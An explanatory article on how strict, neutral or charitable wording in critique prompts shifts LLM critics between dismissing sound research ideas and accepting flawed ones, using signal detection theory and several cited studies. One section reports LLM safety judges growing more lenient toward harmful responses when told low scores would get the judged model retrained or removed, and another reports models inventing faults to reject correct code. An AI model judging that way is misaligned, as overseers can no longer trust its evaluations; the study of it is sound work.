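# Tuning Charitable AI Critique Prompts: Good Ideas Dismissed and Flawed Ideas Accepted

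## A critique prompt as a classifier with two kinds of error

A critique prompt is an instruction to an AI model to find faults in a piece of work. Researchers use such prompts on their own half-formed ideas, and designers of automated research systems use them early in the process to decide which proposals get computing time. Some prompts tell the model to act as a harsh referee, while others tell it to be charitable, either by reading the idea in its best form or by looking for merit before faults. Charitable wording appeals to people who have seen harsh critics reject good ideas, but it may also lead the model to accept flawed ones.

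Whoever receives a critique, however long, mostly either pursues the idea or drops it. That makes the critic a classifier, which sorts ideas into two groups, and it can make two kinds of error: rejecting a good idea or accepting a flawed one. "The critic" here means the model and the prompt together. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a paper on language models as evaluators, argues that if rewording a prompt changes the verdicts, the judge is the model plus the prompt, not the model alone.

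### One idea, then a hundred

Suppose a student wants to know whether irrelevant numbers make a language model worse at arithmetic. The student plans to take 500 word problems, add a sentence containing an irrelevant number to each, and compare the model's accuracy with and without the added sentence. Since any extra sentence might distract the model, the student will also run a control version in which the added sentence contains no number. The plan can test the claim only because it includes this control. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy might come from the extra sentence and have nothing to do with the number.

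A critic can pass or reject the version with the control, and it can pass or reject the version without. Now imagine a pile of 100 proposals, 80 of them sound and 20 flawed, and a fairly strict critic working through it. (The pile and all its numbers are invented.)

| | Critic passes it | Critic rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Idea is sound** (80) | Correct pass: 48 | False dismissal: 32 |
| **Idea is flawed** (20) | False acceptance: 4 | Correct rejection: 16 |

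D is the share of sound ideas that the critic dismisses, here 32/80 = 0.40. A is the share of flawed ideas that it accepts, here 4/20 = 0.20. Because the denominators differ, the sum of D and A isn't useful by itself. The base rate, π, is the share of ideas in the pile that are sound, here 0.80, and doesn't depend on the critic.

These two errors have many names in the literature. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which is close to the usage here. "False positive" is easier to misread because its meaning depends on which case a paper treats as positive. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can judge research proposals, treats a sound proposal as the positive case, so its false positive is a false acceptance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies models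 that audit other models' recommendations, treats rejection as the positive case, so its false alarm is a false dismissal. Matching the two papers' rates by name would therefore confuse one error with the other.

### Moving the threshold

We can describe a critic as scoring how good each idea looks from 1 to 10 and passing every idea that reaches a minimum score, its threshold. Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, calls this threshold the criterion, c, and distinguishes it from d′, which measures how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, here good and flawed ideas. A language model need not compute such a score for this description to apply, as long as its verdicts behave as if it did.

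The strict critic above passed ideas at 7 or more. Here is the same critic, on the same pile, at other thresholds.

| Passes an idea scoring | Sound ideas passed (of 80) | Flawed ideas passed (of 20) | D | A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more (everything) | 80 | 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 5 or more | 68 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 78% |
| 7 or more | 48 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 64% |
| 9 or more | 20 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 39% |
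| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20% |

Each row gives one operating point, the pair (A, D) that this model, prompt and threshold produce. All the points that one critic can reach form its tradeoff curve, usually plotted as an ROC curve with 1 − D on the vertical axis and A on the horizontal. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both errors requires a critic with a different curve.

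The last column shows why accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead. The critic that passes everything catches no flawed ideas, but it has the highest accuracy in the table, 80%, because 80% of the ideas are sound. The strict critic catches 16 of the 20 flawed ideas and scores 64%. If only 10 of the 100 ideas were sound, a critic that rejected everything would score 90%. Accuracy weights D and A by the shares of sound and flawed ideas in the set being judged. It also counts every mistake as equally bad, which may be wrong when a false acceptance does far more or far less harm than a false dismissal.

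The share of ideas that a critic passes is no better as a guide. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what a fallible judge will report on average. In the present symbols,

share passed = π(1 − D) + (1 − π)A.

With the threshold at 7, the critic passes 52 ideas from a pile that contains 80 sound ones, so the pass rate greatly understates the pile's quality. At 5 it passes 78, which is close to 80 only because it accepts 10 flawed ideas and rejects 12 sound ones, and these errors nearly cancel. Lee and colleagues show that the errors cancel exactly when π equals A/(A + D). The pass rate overstates the share of sound ideas when π is below that value and understates it when π is above.

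### Sound, plausible, novel, important

D and A are meaningful only if "sound" has a narrow definition and someone knows which ideas meet it. Ho and colleagues ask whether the proposed experiments can adequately test the hypothesis and support the conclusions the researcher hopes to draw. They look for flaws a reader can see before anyone runs an experiment, such as a poor baseline, test data that leaks into training, or a metric that doesn't measure what the claim is about. They leave out novelty, presentation and whether the hypothesis will turn out to be true. Under PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers*, reviewers similarly judge whether the plan in a study protocol will "allow testing of the stated hypotheses", and the journal does not select papers for importance.

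Plausibility is the probability, before the experiment, that the claim is true. Soundness depends on whether the results would come out differently if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the student with the arithmetic problems now suspects that the word "purple" is what hurts performance. Hardly anyone would expect that to be true, but the same 500 problems, with "purple" in the added sentence and another colour in the control, would test the new claim as well as the old design tested the old one. Readers judge plausibility by comparing a claim with what is already familiar, so an unfamiliar claim seems unlikely at first, however good the plan is. A critic that rejects the purple study because the claim is silly has made a false dismissal, even if the experiment later finds no effect.

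Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, has a case from physics. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published some simple experiments which purported to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could pass on energies of up to a hundred electron volts. The physicists whom Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments. None of them believed the result either, or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi's view was that they missed nothing by ignoring it. So implausibility can be a perfectly good reason to bet against a claim. It doesn't locate a flaw in the method, though, and those physicists had no flaw to point to. (Nor does failing to find a flaw prove that there is none.)

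Soundness is also distinct from novelty and importance, and two large machine-learning conferences reflect this in their 2026 reviewing rules. ICML has reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, and reminds them that a modest paper can be sound and that a high-impact paper must meet the same technical standard. NeurIPS has a category for highly novel ideas too large for one paper to validate, but those papers must still be technically sound.

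Prompts are often sloppier than this. The standard prompt that Ho and colleagues give their models describes the low category as "weak scientific contribution" and lists a trivial hypothesis as one sign of it. A model that followed the prompt exactly would reject a careful test of a trivial claim, even though such a test is sound by the paper's own definition.

### Two places where confidence enters

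"Confident" can describe the author or the critic. An author's confidence is part of the text that the critic reads. The same design can be described with "this experiment will settle the question" or "this experiment may give some indication". Authors can also express confidence by reporting checks they have already done, such as verifying the baseline or ruling out leakage. Chen and colleagues describe such a report, when one model submits it to another, as "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". The report may be true, but it doesn't change the design under review.

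The critic also reports how certain it is of its verdict. Chen and colleagues have their auditing models give a number from 0 to 100, and Ho and colleagues ask for 1 to 5, much as ICML asks of its human reviewers. On the ICML scale, a 5 means that the reviewer is absolutely certain and has checked the details carefully, while a 1 is an educated guess. The number measures certainty about the verdict rather than the quality of the idea, so a critic can reject an idea with a confidence of 5. *HALLMARK* (2026), a paper on models that check citations, points out that confidence is useful only if it separates the critic's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

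An accepted confident error is a false acceptance in which the author stated the flawed idea confidently, however certain the critic was. If the student drops the control and promises a conclusive result, passing the plan is an accepted confident error even when the critic hesitates and gives a certainty of 2. When the student describes the same plan modestly and the critic passes it with a 5, the critic is overconfident, but the mistake is an ordinary false acceptance. A record of the critic's mistakes therefore needs separate columns for the author's confidence and the critic's.

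### How much a pass is worth

D and A start from the truth about an idea and give the chance of a verdict. The person holding the verdict wants the reverse: given that the critic passed this idea, how likely is it to be sound? Bayes' rule answers that, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite. Sound ideas that pass make up π(1 − D) of the pile, and flawed ideas that pass make up (1 − π)A. Divide the first by the second:

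odds that a passed idea is sound = π/(1 − π) × (1 − D)/A.

The first factor is the odds before the critique, and the second is how much the critique changes them. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the rule for any checker that accepts or rejects candidate answers, and notes that the check changes nothing when the second factor equals 1. A critic that passes everything has D = 0 and A = 1, which makes the second factor 1.

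For the strict critic the factor is 0.60/0.20 = 3. If half the ideas in a pile are sound (π = 0.5), the prior odds are 1 to 1, the odds after a pass are 3 to 1, and a passed idea is sound with probability 0.75. If only a tenth are sound (π = 0.1), as is perhaps the case for the raw output of a brainstorming session, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the odds after a pass are 1 to 3, and the probability falls to 0.25. In a pile of 100 such ideas, the critic passes 6 of the 10 sound ones and 18 of the 90 flawed ones, so 6 of the 24 passed ideas are sound. A pass from the same critic, with the same error rates, is therefore mostly reliable in the first pile and usually wrong in the second. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) makes the same distinction for models that check solutions to problems, where the error rates describe the checker alone and the share of accepted answers that are correct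 also depends on the solver.

Relaxing the threshold to 5 lowers the factor to 0.85/0.50 = 1.7. In the pile with π = 0.1, an idea that passes then has only about a 0.16 probability of being good.

Rejections follow the same rule with D/(1 − A) as the factor, which for the strict critic is 0.40/0.80, or one half. In the original pile, where the prior odds were 4 to 1, a rejected idea is still twice as likely to be sound as flawed (32 against 16 in the first table). In the pile with π = 0.1, only 4 of the 76 rejected ideas are sound. Whether a strict critic's rejections are worth rechecking therefore depends heavily on where the ideas came from.

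These calculations all assume that D and A stay the same when the pile changes. If the flaws in the second pile are mostly of a kind this critic overlooks, A is higher than 0.20 for that pile, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas that pass are good.

### Reading charitably and judging leniently

"Be charitable" can mean interpreting an unclear proposal generously or lowering the standard for passing it. Suppose the student's proposal says only that the altered problems will be compared "with matched insertions". A hurried critic sees no control and rejects the plan. A charitable reader takes the phrase to mean added sentences that are alike except for the number, because a competent author would most likely have meant that. The reader then writes that version down and judges it by the usual standard. A lenient judge finds the phrase vague and doubts that there is a control at all, but passes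 the plan anyway.

A prompt fragment for charitable reading:

> First restate the idea in the strongest form its text supports.
> Then judge that version by your normal standard, and reject it if the method cannot test the claim.

And one for a lenient verdict:

> Give this idea the benefit of the doubt.
> Reject it only if you are certain that the method cannot test the claim.

The second fragment lowers the threshold without changing how the critic reads the idea, so D should fall and A should rise. The first fragment changes what the critic scores but not the threshold, so it could in principle rescue sound ideas that were explained badly without letting in flawed ones. However, the critic may repair the idea while restating it. If it adds a control the student never thought of, it approves its own version and the student runs the flawed one. ICML tells reviewers that authors should generally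 agree with the summary that opens a review. The critic's restatement can be tested the same way, by asking whether the student would recognise the plan.

A prompt that says only "be charitable" leaves the model to pick between the two. If D then falls, we can't tell from that alone which one it picked.

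## How strict and charitable wording changes what the critic lets through

Ho and colleagues ran the most direct test of how wording affects D and A, giving 12 models the same research proposals under a neutral prompt and a strict one. On average across the models, the strict prompt cut A, the share of flawed proposals accepted, from 74.0% to 19.9%, but raised D, the share of sound proposals dismissed, from 8.2% to 63.8%.

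### The same proposals under two prompts

The proposals come from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers score soundness separately from other qualities. Ho and colleagues began with 35,209 submissions and kept those whose reviewers were reasonably confident and close to agreement about soundness. They labeled papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as flawed. They dropped the papers in between, which probably makes the test easier than judging real ideas, many of which are borderline. A model then turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments, in nearly the original words, without the results. After an automated check of the extracted claims against the papers, 1,099 proposals remained, 641 sound and 458 flawed.

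One of the flawed proposals is based on the claim that taking absolute values inside a neural network will make it well suited to generating images. The proposed test is to look at the output of one small network trained on handwritten digits.

Under the neutral prompt, the model plays an expert reviewer who writes a step-by-step justification and then labels the proposal low or high. Under the strict prompt, it plays a strict area chair (the person at a conference who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision). It must choose low by default, prefer low when information is incomplete or ambiguous, and penalise listed faults such as vague methods and weak baselines. The student whose plan promises only "matched insertions" would probably get a low label on the ambiguity rule alone, even if the intended control was good.

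Here are seven of the 12 models, with every rate in per cent.

| Model | A, neutral | A, strict | D, neutral | D, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0 | 60.7 | 0.6 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 75.0 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 86.2 | 49.7 | 15.4 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3 | 23.6 | 1.9 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 27.8 | 2.8 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 81.2 |
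| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 100.0 |
| **Mean of all 12** | 74.0 | 19.9 | 8.2 | 63.8 |

For each error, all 12 models moved in the same direction but by very different amounts, so how strict a prompt is depends on the model. Under identical strict wording, LLaMA still accepted most of the flawed proposals, while GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099. A critic that rejects everything is as uninformative as one that passes everything, so GPT-5.4's perfect A under the strict prompt is misleading. It already had the lowest A of any model under the neutral prompt. Kimi passed flawed proposals slightly more often than sound ones under both prompts, and the strict wording only made it reject more of each.

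These are no longer the newest models, and a newer one could start from quite different error rates.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy hides the effect of the prompt's wording. Its accuracy, computed from the two error rates and the sizes of the two groups, is 68.4% under the neutral prompt and 68.8% under the strict one.

The strict prompt changes the critic's decisions a great deal. Under the neutral prompt, the critic accepts about 329 of the 458 flawed proposals and dismisses about 18 of the 641 sound ones. Under the strict prompt, it accepts about 127 flawed proposals and dismisses about 215 sound ones. The strict wording therefore stops roughly 200 more flawed proposals but also dismisses roughly 200 more sound ones. The total number of mistakes barely changes because the two groups happen to be similar in size and the two shifts cancel.

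The prompt also changes how informative each verdict is. Before any critique, 58% of these proposals are sound. Among those that pass Opus under the neutral prompt, 65% are sound, so a pass is weak evidence of soundness. A rejection is much stronger evidence of a flaw, since only about 12% of rejected proposals are sound. Under the strict prompt, 77% of passed proposals are sound, but so are 39% of rejected ones, so a researcher who abandons everything the strict critic rejects loses a lot of good work.

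GPT-5.4 has no such balance. Its accuracy falls from about 70% to 42%, which is simply the share of flawed proposals in the set.

### How far to trust the labels

ICLR's reviewers read finished papers, including the results, so they may have marked down a study because an experiment went wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen from the plan. To check for this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Measured against those labels, the strict prompt lowers mean A from 64.8% to 15.0% and raises mean D from about 9% to about 67%. The figures are nearly the same on the proposals where the experts and the ICLR labels agree. So the trade-off doesn't depend on which group supplies the labels, although each expert label is one researcher's opinion.

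The expert labels also show that a summary score can mislead. The published scores imply that the experts called 86 of the 327 proposals sound, about a quarter. In that set, switching to the strict prompt raises average accuracy from about 50% to about 71%. In the full set, where most proposals are sound, the same switch lowers it from about 64% to about 54%. The error rates are similar in both sets, and the different mix of proposals is enough to reverse which prompt scores higher.

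Most of the strict critics' extra dismissals of "sound" proposals look like mistakes. If the critics were instead catching real flaws that reviewers had missed, D should drop sharply among proposals whose papers ICLR later picked for a talk or a spotlight, since those had survived further selection. It drops only from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Ho and colleagues tested whether a neutral critic pays attention to the plan by planting mismatches in 100 sound proposals and giving them to GPT-5.4. They left each hypothesis alone but replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from a different field, so that the experiment could no longer test the claim. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of the originals and one of the altered versions, so it can detect when an experiment has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Yet it accepted 35.4% of the proposals with naturally occurring flaws. How often a critic accepts flawed proposals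 therefore depends heavily on the kind of flaw, and testing it only on crude planted errors will make it look far better than it is. They ran this test only on GPT-5.4, which was already the least lenient of the 12 models.

A speech-processing proposal with a subtler flaw claims that a new method will need less computation, but none of its metrics measure computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission, called it important, and still labelled the proposal high. Ho and colleagues suspect that models often give too little weight to weaknesses they have already found. If they are right, some false acceptances happen after the critic has noticed the flaw, and wording that changes how much a known flaw counts could change the verdict even if the critic finds nothing new.

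There is little evidence that this leniency comes from training that makes models agreeable. One model from the Qwen family accepted 81% of flawed proposals both before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. In the same family, A rose from 69% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 81% in the 35-billion-parameter one, while D fell. Giving the critic related literature to read also left much of the problem in place.

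### Which way to decide when in doubt

The strict prompt changes the role, the default and the checklist at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes affected the verdicts. Other researchers have varied such elements more or less separately, though mostly on material other than research ideas.

The default verdict probably matters most, because a short proposal leaves much unsaid and the critic has to do something with the gaps. Asking only for a critical tone can achieve little. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5-mini to review papers by a critical standard and to scrutinise weaknesses as carefully as strengths. They also gave it a reference paper for each possible score. The model still rated the weaker papers higher than human reviewers had. Ho and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to choose low unless the evidence was clear, and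 it accepted none of the flawed proposals but dismissed 99.8% of the sound ones. These results fit the idea that "reject unless" changes a review's verdict, whereas "be critical" mostly changes its tone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and material differ and an inflated rating is not the same as a pass.

The default can also favour passing. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for a rare bone disease, GPT-4o screened titles and abstracts by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the reviewers kept every "maybe". The model found all 13 studies that humans finally selected and wrongly let in 96 others. Finding all 13 is limited evidence that the model rarely misses relevant studies, because a screener that misses one in ten would still find all 13 about a quarter of the time. The reviewers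 did not run a strict version for comparison, so the study cannot show how many of the 96 were due to the default.

Sometimes the default is set in the software rather than the prompt. The pipeline in *Toward Auto-Research* (2026), which searches published papers for combinations that might make new research ideas, counts a missing, unreadable or timed-out judgement as a pass. The developers chose this because later stages can stop a bad idea. They haven't yet measured how many good ideas the judge still rejects.

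### Giving the critic a charitable role

Many people start by giving the model a role, such as "you are a supportive mentor" or "you are a harsh referee". *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether models keep such a role when the facts conflict with it. The study used a system for rating political statements, in which three models act as critical, balanced and charitable advocates. The charitable prompt resembles those people write for research ideas. It tells the model to interpret ambiguity positively, consider good intentions and score generously in borderline cases, which mixes charitable reading with a lenient verdict. Each statement came with a fact-check report by another model, and a further rule gave the fact-check priority over the role.

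Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the charitable advocate on 30 statements, five times each. A second model, Mistral Large, then classified the stance of the 150 explanations and called only 15 of them charitable and 69 critical. Dietrich next rewrote the prompt so that the advocate should look for a valid core even in a statement that the fact-check contradicted. That raised the charitable share to 39%, but Claude's stance depended on how it scored the statement's factual quality. It was charitable every time the score was positive, about half the time when it was zero, and never when it was negative.

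Those scores are Claude's own, from the same run as the explanation, so they can't prove that the facts made Claude critical. Claude may have turned critical for some other reason and scored the statement to match. Changing the fact-checker gives slightly better evidence. On German statements, Claude's charitable share fell from 48% to 33% when a fact-checker that found 2.5 contradictions per statement replaced one that found 1.3. There was no such drop on English statements, or for Mistral Large on German ones.

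Mistral Large followed the rewritten prompt more closely. Of its English explanations, 67% were classified as charitable, including 31% of those in which it had scored the facts negatively. Mistral Large also classified its own texts in this comparison, which may have raised these percentages.

Dietrich measured stance, and nobody had labelled the statements sound or flawed, so the experiment yields neither D nor A. It does show that some models drop a charitable role they were asked to take once they have evidence against the thing they are judging. If this carries over to research ideas, a charitable role would do little for a plan in which the critic has found a definite fault. It would matter more for unclear plans, and for flawed ones whose fault the critic has missed.

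### "Is it sound?" against "Is it flawed?"

A prompt can ask whether an idea is sound or whether it is flawed. These questions aren't quite interchangeable, even though a "yes" to one should mean a "no" to the other. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put both forms of such questions to 14 models in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. The models judged whether answers were true, texts were toxic, sentences were grammatical, and responses gave real help towards a prohibited goal. The researchers counted how often a model contradicted itself, such as by calling the same text both toxic and non-toxic.

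Every model contradicted itself at least sometimes. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 did so on 5.8% of items, GPT-4o on 7.6%, and the smallest LLaMA model on 66%. Rates can also differ widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. One mid-sized Qwen model contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar items and 71% of the toxicity items. Some of these contradictions may be ordinary variation between runs, since not every model lets the user turn randomness off.

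A model that leans towards "yes" passes more ideas when the question is "Is this sound?" and rejects more when it is "Is this flawed?". Rewording the question can therefore look like a change in how charitable or harsh the critic is. The lean differs by model family. LLaMA-3.3-70B said "yes" 2.4 percentage points more often than the average of the 14 models, and GPT-5 1.4 points less often. Hwang and colleagues centred this measure on the group average, so a positive value means only that a model agrees more than the others do. They report contradictions and yes-rates, not errors against the correct answers, so their study shows that verdicts shift but not how D or A changes.

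### Mentioning what the verdict will lead to

People who write critique prompts often add context, such as "the student will drop the project if you reject this", and one such sentence can matter. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same 1,520 AI-written responses safe or unsafe, first with no mention of consequences and then with one of three added messages: that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

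The researchers knew each response's type, so both errors can be measured. Here, a clearly safe response represents a sound idea, and a subtly harmful one represents a flawed idea. The retraining message had these effects on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help.

| Judge | D, no message | D, retraining | A, no message | A, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.0% | 7.3% | 61.3% | 67.3% |
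| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9.4% | 6.0% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 12.0% | 61.3% | 67.3% |

All three judges became more lenient, accepting a few more safe responses but also more of the harmful ones. Oddly, the largest shift on this set came from the message about release to millions of users, which should make a careful judge more careful. It raised DeepSeek-R1's A from 66.9% to 76.7%.

The effect is modest and inconsistent. Each percentage is based on about 150 responses, so a six-point shift means about nine changed verdicts. On a second collection of prompts, Qwen became slightly stricter towards subtly harmful responses under two of the messages. Averaged over both collections and all types of response, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2 to 3.5 points. That is a small change compared with the effect of Ho and colleagues' strict prompt, but these messages were only a sentence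 or two long and contained no instruction about how to judge.

### Demanding reasons and repairs

Critique prompts nearly always ask for an explanation, and often for a fix. Jin and Chen tested how these requests affect a critic's judgments of computer code, where the labels are firmer because benchmark designers supplied a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks. Five models judged every program under three prompts. The simplest asked only whether the code met its specification. The next also asked for a reason, and the fullest asked for a reason and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

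The effect is clearest in GPT-4o. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of correct programs it rejected (D) rose from 26.2% with the plain question to 58.5% with the request for a reason and 73.2% with the request for a repair. The share of buggy programs it accepted (A) fell from 2.4% to zero. It rejected 77 more correct programs and 4 more buggy ones. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, it rejected 267 more correct programs and 19 more buggy ones.

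The fullest prompt has GPT-4o answer yes or no before it writes its reasons and its repair, so the extra rejections can't have come from anything it generated while writing the explanation. The instruction to explain and repair after a rejection was apparently enough to cause them.

The other models were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the same way on HumanEval but not as far, with D rising from 26.2% to 36.0% and A falling from 2.4% to 0.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed when asked for a reason and became somewhat stricter when asked for a repair. Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval when asked for reasons, with A rising from 6.7% to 14.6% and D falling from 35.9% to 31.1%. Only the request for a repair made it strict, with D at 48.8%. Whether "explain your answer" will make a critic harsher or more lenient can't be assumed without testing it on the model in question.

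Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. Nearly half (48%) were alleged errors in the program's logic, often with no example to show them. Another 14% were requirements that the specification did not contain. Complaints about style and speed were rare. The models were mostly inventing faults, which can read as convincingly as real ones. So a prompt to "find the problems and suggest fixes" may already be strict, however friendly the rest of it sounds.

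### The missing charitable test

All the experimental evidence on research ideas already labelled sound or flawed compares neutral wording with strict wording. A search found no such test of a charitable prompt, so conclusions about charitable wording are inferences.

The closest substitute is a study of finished papers. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had a model review 1,963 ICLR submissions in several roles, including a default reviewer, a critical one biased towards rejection and a permissive one biased towards acceptance. They compared the verdicts with the conference's decisions and reported the average of 1 − D and 1 − A. A critic that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50% on this measure. The default reviewer scored 71.5%, the permissive one 50.3% and the critical one 50.1%. The permissive reviewer's accuracy was 46.8%, close to what it would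 have got by accepting every paper, and the critical reviewer's was 53.6%, close to what it would have got by rejecting every paper.

The permissive role therefore seems to have removed almost all rejections, justified or not, which is a reason for caution about telling a critic to lean towards "yes". Charitable reading remains untested, because a bias towards acceptance doesn't involve it. The setting also differs from a test of charitable critique prompts, since the model saw complete papers with results and a conference weighs novelty and importance as well as soundness.

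Still, charitable wording could help the average critic only a little on the sound proposals in Ho and colleagues' study. Under the neutral prompt, that critic dismisses only 8.2% of the 641 sound proposals, so a charitable prompt could rescue at most about 53. The average critic also rejects 26% of the 458 flawed proposals, or about 119, and lenient wording could turn any of those rejections into acceptances. Charitable wording could help more with GPT-5.4, which dismisses a quarter of the sound proposals under neutral wording.

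If a critic rejects nearly everything, deleting "reject unless" from its prompt may rescue most of the good ideas, even without a request to be charitable, but it will also let in many flawed ones. In the experiment, the average share of good ideas dismissed (D) was 63.8% with the strict wording and 8.2% without it, while the average share of flawed ideas accepted (A) was 19.9% with it and 74.0% without it.

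## Whether charity moves the threshold or improves judgement

When a charitable prompt leads a critic to dismiss fewer good ideas, the critic may have become better at telling good ideas from flawed ones, or it may only have become more lenient. A fall in D fits both explanations. Signal detection theory gives a way to distinguish them.

### Two humps and a line

If a critic forms an overall impression of each idea's merit, we can plot these impressions from worst to best for the sound ideas and for the flawed ones. Each group forms a hump. The sound hump lies further to the right, but the two overlap because some sound ideas look bad and some flawed ones look good. The critic accepts every idea to the right of its threshold. D is the part of the sound hump to the left of the threshold, and A is the part of the flawed hump to the right. Moving the threshold left lowers D and raises A. Lowering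 both requires the humps to move apart or get narrower.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are bell curves of equal width. Each error rate then fixes how far the line is from the centre of one hump. The function z makes the conversion: it takes a proportion and returns the point on a standard bell curve that has this proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. With "pass" as the yes response,

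d′ = z(1 − D) − z(A)

c = −½[z(1 − D) + z(A)].

The first number, d′, is the distance between the centres of the humps. When d′ is zero, the critic passes sound and flawed ideas equally often. The second, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means a strict critic, and a negative c means a lenient one. When c is zero, the error rates D and A are equal, at 31% each if d′ is 1 and 16% each if d′ is 2.

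### Strict wording in these terms

We can calculate d′ and c from the error rates that Ho and colleagues report for their neutral and strict prompts. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97.2% of the sound proposals and 71.8% of the flawed ones. The z values are 1.91 and 0.58, so d′ is 1.33 and c is −1.24. Under the strict prompt, it passed 66.4% and 27.8%, with z values of 0.42 and −0.59, so d′ is 1.01 and c is 0.08. The threshold moved from far on the lenient side to almost exactly the midpoint. The distributions for sound and flawed proposals also seem to have moved closer together.

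| Model | d′, neutral | d′, strict | c, neutral | c, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.44 | −2.28 | −0.49 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.69 | 0.74 | −0.97 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.46 | −1.94 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.22 | 0.98 | −1.46 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.30 | 0.70 | −0.98 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.33 | 1.01 | −1.24 | 0.08 |
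| **From the mean rates of all 12** | 0.75 | 0.49 | −1.02 | 0.60 |

Two of the 12 models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, rejected every flawed proposal under the strict prompt, which leaves d′ undefined. In the other ten, c rose by 1.1 to 2.8. d′ fell by 0.2 to 0.6 in seven of those ten and barely changed in the other three. So the strict prompt made none of the ten noticeably better at judging, and it may have made most of them worse. If Opus had kept its d′ of 1.33 while accepting the same 27.8% of flawed proposals, it would have dismissed about 23% of the sound ones. It actually dismissed 33.6%, or about 70 more of the 641 sound proposals.

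The drop for Opus is 0.32, with a standard error of roughly 0.14 if the two runs are treated as independent, so it is only moderately convincing on its own. The bottom row of the table uses rates averaged across critics and does not describe any actual critic. When critics have different thresholds, averaging their rates can give a point below all of their curves. Under the neutral prompt, the 12 individual values of d′ average 0.86, while the bottom row gives 0.75.

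Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem, because z is infinite there. A common fix, which Chen and colleagues use, is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before dividing. For GPT-5.4, which rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict prompt, this gives a d′ of −0.10 and a c of 3.1. The −0.10 comes entirely from the set having more sound proposals than flawed ones, so any critic that rejected everything in the set would get the same value.

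The assumption of equal widths matters more. If flawed proposals vary more than sound ones in how good they look to Opus, with a hump about 1.28 times as wide, then both of Opus's operating points lie on a single curve, and the strict prompt only moved the threshold. The apparent loss of d′ would come from using a formula that assumes equally wide humps. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found clearly unequal widths in three small language models answering trivia questions, but there the correct answers varied more than the wrong ones, the opposite of what this explanation requires. However, Cacioli measured merit by the probability a model gave its own answer, which may behave quite differently from an impression of someone else's research plan.

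### Wording and thresholds in other tasks

In a much broader experiment, prompts mostly moved the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including some that prioritised refusing harm and others that prioritised answering. A refusal here corresponds to rejecting an idea. After accounting for model and clarity, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold, but only 8% of the remaining variation in d′. All 13 models were more ready to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts.

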